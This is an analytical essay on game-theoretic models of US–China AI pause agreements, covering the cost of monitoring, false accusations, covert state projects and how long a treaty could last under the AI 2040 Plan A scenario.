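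Evaluators have difficulty passing on what they learn. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A rival therefore has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and METR itself was quite uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Two hostile governments would find it harder to rely on an evaluator's judgement than two companies in the same country would, and a government with a secret project would not invite evaluators into it.

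In the extension, deployment also eventually reveals every model. A state seeking a hidden military advantage, however, would have no reason to announce it, so the lag before others learned of its model could last until the advantage was decisive.

### Slow news that a rival has stopped

A government also needs to know when its rival has complied. In one version of the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. Stopping is permanent, and the danger ends only when both firms have stopped.

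If news travels slowly, a firm that stops first may lose ground for a long time while the danger continues. Below a critical monitoring speed, racing until disaster is therefore an equilibrium. In a version with a constant hazard, this speed is

(discount rate × α) / (hazard − α + β).

In the paper's example, the discount rate is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard is 1, so the critical speed is 1/15. The firms may race forever if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, but they stop in finite time in every equilibrium if it takes less.

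This standard is low, since at the critical speed the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before disaster does. Stopping first is still worthwhile because a safe, permanent halt is worth 10 in the example and a race only about 1.2. The result therefore depends on the firms continuing to profit from their existing technology after they stop, with no remaining danger.

Even with fast monitoring, each firm would rather stop second. Both therefore hold out for a while in a "war of attrition" and develop the technology further than they would under perfect monitoring. As the average delay falls, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

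Faster news can do harm when each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm could stop at the same time as its rival, or it could keep racing until it had proof that the rival had stopped. The faster the news, the cheaper it is to wait for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational:

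- If news takes between about 2.3 and 4 units of time to arrive, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, both firms race in every equilibrium.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first because a rational rival will soon follow, and a race between two rational firms is no longer certain.

Small improvements in monitoring can therefore make an agreement worse, though larger ones can make it better. Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever would still be about 30% at this level of trust.

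In this model, news that a firm has stopped is always true, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A state with a secret project would try to make its rivals believe it had stopped while it continued to work. A rival that believed this and dismantled its own programme would have no way to respond when it discovered the deception, so states that distrust each other have good reason to prefer a reversible halt.

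## Checking that both sides would accept the agreement

The models so far mostly cover whether each state would keep an agreement it has already signed. But a government that receives a draft treaty can join and comply, join and cheat, or stay out, and the agreement works only if joining and complying is the best option. Intrusive inspections and heavy penalties make cheating less attractive, but they can also make staying out more attractive, so states may refuse to sign an agreement strong enough to deter cheating.

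### The most that monitoring can cost

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one state proposes a level of monitoring and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to an open race, which gives each state R. If they agree, each state pays for monitoring in advance, and it pays the same amount whether it then complies or cheats. The cost therefore drops out of the choice between complying and cheating, but it still affects the choice between joining and staying out. A state that means to comply will join only if C minus the monitoring cost is at least R, which means

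monitoring cost ≤ C − R.

In the running example this consent limit is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 for each state. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of it, and the other 0.6 is what a state saves by not running an active programme.

In Gan's model, each state's monitoring cost is 27 times the monitoring intensity, which is the monthly rate at which inspectors would find a violation. If inspectors have 12 months to catch a violator, achieving the 32% chance of detection that deters cheating costs each state 0.86, which leaves it 0.64 better off than in a race. If monitoring were twice as expensive, it would cost each state 1.72 and both would refuse the agreement.

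The limit also caps how much detection the states can buy. Spending the whole 1.5 gives them a 49% chance of catching a violator in time, and a 90% chance would cost each of them 5.2. In this example, then, two governments can afford to deter a rational cheat but can't afford to protect themselves against one that tries anyway. (The monitoring needed for deterrence also grows during a pause, which is how Gan works out how long an agreement can last.)

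The figure of 27 is illustrative, as is the assumption that a race would give each side half the control over advanced AI. Suppose the leader would get 65% instead. The follower's consent limit falls to 1.32, but the monitoring needed to deter it now costs 1.49, so the follower refuses. The leader's limit is 1.68, so both would sign if the leader paid between 0.17 and 0.19 of the follower's bill. At 70%, no division of the bill would work, because the monitoring would cost the two states more than they would gain together.

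### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this cost is usually negligible next to the cost of arming. They think the obstacle to most agreements is that an inspector who can confirm compliance also learns things that would help in a war or an arms race.

In their model, State A wants State B not to arm. B can stay closed, so that A has to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect, but it also improves A's prospects in a conflict. A deal then has to meet two requirements:

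- Monitoring must be good enough that B would not risk cheating (transparency).
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal (security).

If A's own intelligence already meets the first requirement, the two states can make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open deal", which is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements.

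The running example roughly illustrates this. Suppose inspections certain to detect a violation would also give A secrets worth 3 in a race, and inspections less likely to detect one would reveal proportionally less. A gets 2.5 by keeping the agreement, or 1.0 plus the value of the secrets by breaking it openly. It keeps the agreement as long as the secrets are worth no more than 1.5, so the chance of detection can't exceed 50%. Since a 32% chance is enough to deter B, anything from 32% to 50% works. If the secrets were worth 5, the chance of detection couldn't exceed 30%, which is too low to deter B, so no level of inspection would work.

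Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The states could improve detection until it deterred cheating, even if it was still imperfect. This is surprising because fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why arms control fails. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

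Their evidence comes from three rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

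Between the world wars, Britain, France, the United States and others limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed limits on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so limits would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

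During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer sites. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

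The missile treaty is the most informative of these cases because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection method changed. The Soviet leadership had also changed, though, so the new method may not fully explain the agreement. The Iraqi case is a reason not to treat a refused inspection as proof of cheating, though that rule otherwise seems sensible. A state may refuse because inspectors would see something else it wants to hide.

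### Whether AI inspections could reveal less

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections are riskier when the banned activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. AI is a mixed case. A large data centre takes a long time to build, like a battleship, and satellites can see it. But a forbidden training run inside is hard to tell from civilian work, as in the interwar aircraft industry, because it uses the same chips as ordinary commercial computing. The same buildings may also hold other secrets, including model weights, customers' data and military or intelligence projects.

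AI inspectors might also learn research methods that would speed up their own side's programme, a problem that missile inspections didn't have. In Gan's calibration, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. That figure comes from fitting a scenario rather than from measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a leader has good reason to fear inspectors who understand what they see.

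Inspection methods that disclose less could solve much of this problem at declared sites. The chips with secure processors that Aarne and Petrie describe would do the same job as the missile sensor, because they could report that a training run had stayed within the limit without revealing the model or the data. An independent inspectorate could also see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

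Neither method can find a data centre that nobody has declared. To look for one, inspectors would have to visit military bases and secret laboratories, where the trade-off is worst. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this difficulty by monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants closely and leaving military bases alone. Under a similar AI agreement, military bases would be an obvious place for a violator to hide a project, and the other side would have to rely on satellites, spies and records of chip sales to notice a large one. Less revealing inspections can therefore resolve the trade-off for commercial AI, but only partly for the secret project that most worries the other side.

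A broader ban might need fewer inspections. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been much easier for the interwar powers to check but would have cost their economies a great deal. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on all large collections of chips, whatever their use. Inspectors would only need to count chips, but each state would give up valuable services, so C and the consent limit would both fall.

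### How false accusations limit penalties

A treaty could make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. But inspectors sometimes accuse a state that has complied, so even a state that does not intend to cheat will weigh the risk of being wrongly penalized before it signs.

Let q be the chance that a cheat suffers the penalty and f the chance that a complying member suffers it by mistake. The "fine" below stands for any loss that a penalty causes, including loss of trade or of access to technology. The three options are then worth:

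- **Join and comply:** membership value − compliance cost − f × fine
- **Join and cheat:** membership value + cheating gain − hiding cost − q × fine
- **Stay out:** 0

Complying beats cheating only if

fine > (cheating gain + compliance cost − hiding cost)/(q − f).

Joining beats staying out only if

fine < (membership value − compliance cost)/f.

Suppose membership is worth 0.48, compliance costs 0.20, cheating gains a party 0.35 and hiding it costs 0.10, with q at 50% and f at 6%. These numbers are invented. The fine must then be above 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, and below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67.

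| Chance of punishing a complying member | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 14.0 |
| 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 12% | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| 18% | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.40 (no fine works) |

False accusations narrow the range of workable fines mainly by lowering its upper limit. When the false accusation rate f rises from 2% to 12%, the smallest fine that deters cheating rises by only a quarter, but the largest fine that members will accept falls by five sixths. Better detection widens the range by lowering the smallest fine that deters cheating, and it doesn't make anyone less willing to join, provided that it doesn't increase false accusations or costs.

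In practice it does cost more. Monitoring and mistaken penalties both reduce the same gain, C − R. The next table returns to the running example, with Gan's price for monitoring, a 5% rate of mistaken penalties, and a fine as the only response to cheating.

| Detection | Monitoring cost | Fine must be at least | Fine can be at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 4.7 | 20.0 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
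| 40% | 1.15 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 45% | 1.35 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 48% | 1.47 | 1.6 | 0.6 (no fine works) |

Combining rare inspections with very large fines would cost the least in theory, but it is hard to see who would collect a fine of 4.7 from the United States or China. That fine is more than a successful violator gains in total (3.2). If the largest penalty that anyone could impose on either country is about 2, the agreement needs at least a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and monitoring then uses up most of what the two countries gain by signing.

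### Bargains between a leader and a laggard

A laggard may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, because a pause would keep it in second place. In the L = 2 example from Roussel and colleagues' model, a bargain is possible because the laggard gains much less from racing (0.09) than the leader loses (0.37).

It is difficult for the leader to use money to pay the laggard not to race. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments while continuing its own research, the laggard eventually falls so far behind that it can no longer credibly threaten to race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal.

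*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, studies compensation in the form of knowledge instead. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. In the model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because the shared knowledge keeps the laggard capable of racing if the leader breaks the pact. When the reward for being first is high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get an offer, and one that is only slightly behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

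The leader would give up much less by sharing medical or industrial applications than by sharing frontier AI itself. If it shared frontier AI in Roussel and colleagues' example, the laggard would prefer to pause alongside it only once the gap between them had shrunk from 0.20 to about 0.03. The leader's payoff would then be 0.57, compared with 0.51 if it paused while the laggard raced, so it would have given up nearly all of its lead for a gain of 0.06.

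A pact of this kind also lets the leader punish a cheat by withholding knowledge, much as other agreements can expel a cheat from their benefits. But the shared knowledge may help the laggard's hidden project. Civilian reactors and nuclear weapons at least require different final steps, whereas general methods for training AI are useful for almost everything, so the leader would have to choose carefully what to share.

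The alternative is to make refusal worse. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Trade restrictions, for instance on AI chips, would lower the follower's payoff from refusing to sign. In the case above where the leader would win 65% of control, the follower refuses because monitoring costs 1.49 and its limit is 1.32. If restrictions reduced its payoff from a race by 0.2, its limit would rise to 1.52 and it would sign. If a caught violator faced the same restrictions, the cost of the monitoring needed to deter it would also fall, to 1.34. But the follower would still be in second place and would still get 3.2 from a secret project that succeeded. Threatening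 restrictions only for refusing to sign would get the follower to sign but would not reduce its incentive to cheat.

Carrying out such threats also hurts the country that makes them. In spring 2025 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and imposed triple-digit tariffs. China responded by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American factories need, and three months after the ban the United States allowed the sales, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. China has therefore seen a recent threat of this kind carried out and then partly withdrawn.

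The United States would also need restrictions that it had not yet imposed, or that it would credibly lift in exchange for a deal. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said US technology controls could move toward a transactional approach to China or toward robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely. Either extreme would weaken the threat, because full enforcement would leave little more to restrict, and a government that had already traded its controls for other concessions couldn't offer to lift them in exchange for a pause.

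### Agreements with more than two parties

With two states, a refusal ends the agreement, so the state that refuses gets R. With more than two, a state can stay out while the others pause, and benefit from the lower risk without pausing itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination will become harder if AI development spreads, because there will be more actors to satisfy. It describes a regime that is plausible for now, in which the United States and China reach an agreement and each brings in its allies.

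The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) as arguing that such treaties work when their terms make both participation and compliance self-enforcing, so that states find it worthwhile to join and comply without a world government to compel them.

A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each one that pauses gives up 2.5 and reduces the risk to all ten by an amount worth 1 to each. If all ten pause, each gains 7.5. But any one of them could leave, recover the 2.5 and lose only 1, as long as the others kept pausing. The only stable agreement has three members. Each gains just 0.5, but none leaves, because the remaining two would no longer find it worthwhile to pause. The seven outsiders gain 3 each.

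Trade restrictions can change this. If each member's restrictions reduce every outsider's payoff by 0.2, staying out leaves a state worse off than joining once there are eight members, because an outsider loses 1.6 in trade and gains only 1.5 by not pausing. With fewer members the restrictions are too weak, and the agreement stays at three. Negotiators could avoid this with a clause that brings the treaty into force only when eight states have signed. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals with nearly every country taking part, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it.

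The example with fines has a similar tipping point if the value of membership grows with the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers. Suppose membership is worth 0.8 at full coverage and proportionally less at lower coverage, so that it is worth the 0.48 used above at 60% coverage. Below about 33% coverage, any fine large enough to deter cheating would also keep complying states from joining.

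Non-members are a bigger threat to an AI agreement than they were to the agreement protecting the ozone layer. A country that kept making ozone-depleting chemicals did limited damage, whereas a single capable state outside an AI agreement might overtake all the members, leaving each of them closer to S than to C. A member could also put its hidden project in a country that hadn't signed. The parties therefore need every country that could host a frontier project to join, but they don't need the rest.

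Companies can make commitments too, and Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model what happens when some of them break their word. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 run a race much like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where unsafe development is faster but can cost the winner everything. Before each race, the two can agree to be safe. The model has five types of developer:

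- one that commits, keeps its word and punishes a partner that doesn't
- one that commits and keeps its word but leaves punishment to others
- one that commits and then cheats
- one that refuses to commit and is openly unsafe
- one that refuses to commit but is safe anyway

The first two are safe only with a partner that has also committed. Punishment slows both the cheater and the punisher. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful types spread.

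When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, private and collective interests conflict if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. If punishment hurts the cheat much more than the punisher, developers that keep their word and punish cheats are the most common type in the lower part of this range. Above about 78%, safe development is in each developer's own interest. Below about 33%, openly unsafe developers are the most common, which in this model is the best result for everyone. If punishment hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that commit to safety and then cheat survive.

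When Han and colleagues remove the option to commit and let developers punish all unsafe work, punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little also suppresses risky projects that would have been worthwhile. They therefore argue for voluntary agreements, which penalize only developers that break a promise to work safely. Developers join partly because committed developers race against any that stay out, so an outsider can't free-ride on the others' caution as the seven outsiders do in the example with ten states.

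The argument carries over poorly to secret defection between states. In the model, as in the experiment, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, and partners see each other's choices. If the harm were shared, an openly reckless outsider would endanger every member. Secrecy would have much the same effect as inefficient punishment, which is the condition under which cheats survive. Governments deciding whether to sign an AI treaty also have few earlier examples to copy, while the developers in the model learn from many races.

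## Working out how long an agreement can last

The monitoring costs in the previous section assumed that inspectors have 12 months to catch a violator. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, they have that long only on the first day of a pause. Computing power keeps growing while both countries hold back, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to succeed, and inspectors have to find it sooner. Eventually the monitoring needed to deter a violation costs more than the countries gain from the agreement.

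### Catch-up time

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to pick up, so the follower slows down until it depends almost entirely on its own research.

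Let δ be the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to draw level is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ.

With u = 3.9 and δ = 13.3%, this comes to about 12 months. The follower covers about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. It would have closed the whole gap in six months at its original speed, but by the end it is moving at a fifth of that speed.

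The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements. If catching up takes 12 months, diffusion must supply 58% of the follower's initial progress with an eight-month lead, but 94% with a four-month lead. Gan's full model, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, gives 81% for a six-month lead.

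In that model, computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. During a pause, both countries can use the extra computing power to serve customers, and the gap between their best AI models stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating after 24 months can do its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. Because it borrows no faster, its catch-up time falls by about half, from 12 months to 5.74, rather than three quarters.

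An inspector who tracked only the capability gap would see no change. A fixed deadline for detecting hidden projects can also become too long as the pause continues. Finding a project within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 a new project needs only 8.61 months to overtake the leader, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still be too late.

### The critical window

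The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which Gan first sets at zero. Suppose inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of m per month, with findings arriving at random. They then find it within a window of w months with probability

1 − exp(−mw).

Deterring a violator in the running example takes a 32% chance of detection, so mw must be at least 0.383, and

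m ≥ 0.383/w.

A 12-month window requires a detection rate of 0.0319 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a project, but they would have the required 32% chance of finding it within the first 12.

The consent limit from the previous section caps the rate, m. Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which costs 27m, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

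| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Cost to each country | Payoff from complying, after monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement can last until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a violation in month 24, but each country would have to pay 1.80 to protect a gain of 1.5. If the countries instead kept inspections at the original rate, the chance of catching a violator in time would drop to 17%, and cheating would be worth 2.83, compared with 2.5 for complying.

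### What moves the date

Gan's main case assumes a planned pause of 36 months. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can be supported |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
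| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last through the planned pause. A new secret project started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader is due to restart, so the game no longer applies after that point.

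Preparing for a restart lets the agreement last longer. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, because it uses up part of a window that is already shrinking. A leader that dismantled its research teams to show good faith would therefore need more intrusive inspections of its rival.

**More equal rivals.** A follower that relies on borrowing slows down as it approaches a halted leader, but one with plenty of computing power doesn't. A follower that got 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, instead of 81%, would catch up in 7.6 months at the start of the pause, and the agreement would last only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. Neither country would pay for that much at Gan's price,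 but both would at half the price, because the critical window would then be only 3.45 months.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, a violator is ahead from the first day, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead the violator needs. Gan measures the lead by how far a full-speed programme would get in a given number of months. If a lead of six months' progress is decisive, the agreement can't start. If the decisive lead is 12 months' progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months' progress, until month 22.8. In the bargains described in the previous section, a leader shares technology to win a laggard's compliance. Sharing may make the laggard more willing to sign, but it leaves inspectors less time to catch it cheating.

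**Joint safety research.** In Gan's simulation, a three-year mutual pause carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the risk would fall by about a third, to 1.6%. The game assumes a 10% risk under mutual compliance, which the same proportional cut would reduce to 6.8%. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, while cheating is worth no more than before. The countries have less reason to cheat and more to spend on monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Gan offers this as an illustration of the size of the effect, since it applies a simulated cut to an assumed risk. The agreement would still last longer than it would without joint research if the price of monitoring rose by up to 27%, which leaves some room for the cost of checking the safety research.

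### Why the dates are conditional

Gan calls these dates "conditional boundaries" and says they aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. The window shrinks because computing power grows, but when it becomes too short depends on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence.

How long an agreement can last depends heavily on the value of sole control over advanced AI, which Gan sets at 4. If the value is 8, the critical window is 8.9 months and the agreement ends in about month 11. If it is 2, a secret project is worth no more than complying, even if nobody ever finds it, so no time limit applies.

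The assumed risks matter just as much. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1, when the threat to restart becomes credible, until month 10.4. In the milder version, where an open race carries a 28% risk, the agreement fails in month 0.1 because avoiding a race is worth less. Halving the monitoring price extends it only to month 5.3.

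The game also models each review date separately. The countries either could or could not support an agreement on that date, assuming that a country that complies gets the full benefit of a pause that holds to the end. Governments that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 might value it less in month 12, and it could unravel early, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. But cheaper inspection technology might arrive during the pause and keep the agreement going. In Gan's game, catastrophes happen only at the end. Allowing for earlier ones, or for impatient governments, would make the agreement fail sooner.

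Gan also assumes that the time available to catch a cheating leader stays at 12 months for the whole pause, although the leader's computing power is growing too. If that window also shrinks, and a leader's violation is decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement ends in month 12.4.

### Whether overtaking a halted leader is decisive

The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins its prize by passing the leader's frozen frontier, because both countries are aiming for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for the full 36 months, the follower draws level in month 12. It then has nobody left to borrow from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full pace. The leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6.

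Gan acknowledges that if only finishing first matters, this violation achieves nothing decisive. The model therefore applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to launch a cyberattack or develop new weapons.

A longer pause weakens the objection. By Gan's equations, the undetected follower would finish in about month 48, which in a five-year pause is a year before the leader is due to restart. To finish first, the leader would have to restart by about month 46.

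That still leaves the leader far more time than Gan's main case does. The table calculates the response window under both definitions of success.

| When the secret project starts | Window if overtaking the frozen frontier is decisive | Window if finishing first is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.0 months | About 46 months |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | About 26 months |
| Month 48 | About 2 months | About 11 months |

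Every figure in the last column is above the critical 6.89 months. If only the definition of success changes, and the leader's window stays fixed at 12 months, an agreement that would otherwise fail in month 19 could last the full five years.

### The terms of Plan A

*Agreements Have a Clock* presents its result as a test that *AI 2040: Plan A* and any similar agreement must pass. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not made a deal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

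The main terms are as follows:

- **Chips.** The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the planners estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips.
- **Pace.** Both countries declare their computing power and stop new training runs while they negotiate, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes. They then resume under a ceiling on capabilities, which they raise together. In about 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts, and Gan takes this pause to last five years.
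- **Research.** Companies make all their AI research public, so that neither side can easily hide a breakthrough or profit from keeping one to itself.
- **Growth.** Countries limit their production of robots and computing power to "'only' 4x annual growth", in a passage quoted by *Plan A by AI 2040*. The American cap for 2032 is the equivalent of 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- **Breakdown.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computing power, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

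### Whether a five-year pause passes the test

On Gan's main inputs, the agreement fails in month 19 of 60. The growth cap doesn't help if countries grow as fast as it allows, because quadrupling every year is the same as doubling every six months, the rate Gan already assumes. But growth in the scenario may be slower than the cap allows. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research group Forethought, total computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040, which is roughly one doubling a year.

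Slower growth makes a large difference. The table applies Gan's equations to a 60-month pause, with the leader's window again fixed at 12 months.

| Terms of the agreement | Computing doubles every 6 months | Computing doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main inputs | Month 18.9 | About month 42 |
| With joint safety research | Month 25.5 | About month 54 |
| With monitoring at half price | About month 37 | The whole pause |

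Plan A would therefore need both slower growth and either joint safety research or cheaper monitoring to last close to five years. Monitoring might well be cheap at declared sites. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. However, these figures can't be converted into Gan's price of 27, and they don't cover the search for undeclared sites.

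Plan A also differs from Gan's main case in two ways that affect the result. Plan A's two countries raise the ceiling together and publish their research, so by 2035 they would probably be close to equal. The better comparison is Gan's case of equal rivals, where the agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive. Gan's pause also begins earlier, when AI can fully automate coding, while Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, where Gan's model ends. Gan assumes that research at that level is ten times as fast for the same computing power.

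Controlling chips, by contrast, could make an agreement last much longer. In Gan's model, time runs out because the violator's secret project can draw on a growing supply of computing power. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors failed to trace, and no new ones. Suppose it had 1.5% of its country's chips at the start of the pause and used them all for research. By Gan's equations, it would need about eight years to make the progress that a full-speed programme starting on the same day would make in its first year. Scott Alexander reports a similar estimate from the planners, who think such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

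If the chip controls work, a hidden project advances slowly and the agreement can last longer. The project speeds up again if new chips escape the controls or researchers publish an algorithm that needs far fewer of them. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan and describes its arguments about covert projects as plausible but heavily dependent on guesses about how much computing power such a project would need.

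The chips in the declared data centres may be the greater danger. Forethought's critique cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the pause. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the pause might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that used its audited data centres for a forbidden project would be caught at once, but its rival would have only days or hours to respond. Forethought warns that each side, fearing this, would be tempted to move first.

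The AI Futures Project accepts that unused computing power is "dry tinder" that could make a breakdown more dangerous, and proposes mutually assured compute destruction for this reason. That threat would have to take effect much faster than the restart in Gan's game, which can wait for months. *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main source of risk, since researchers would also know more about making AI safe by the time of a breakdown, but its author was unsure how to analyse the threat of destruction.

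A much tighter cap on computing power would slow AI progress and leave less computing power for a race if the agreement collapsed. But it would also reduce the economic growth that gives governments and voters a reason to support the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* makes this point about Plan S, the AI Futures Project's alternative of a nearly complete pause with no fixed end, and also predicts that covert projects would be a greater risk under Plan S.

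## Estimating the inputs from AI evidence and past violations

The models need estimates of what a secret project would gain, how likely others are to find it, how long finding it would take, and how quickly they could respond. So far, most of these numbers have come from invented examples or a scenario. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI agreement, but evidence about chips, data centres and older treaties can narrow the ranges.

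### What a hidden project could achieve

The gain from cheating depends on how far a project can get with hidden chips. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

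Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a unit, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months, and 100,000 could do it in one month. The 10,000-chip run would finish within the 12-month response window that *Agreements Have a Clock* uses for the start of a pause.

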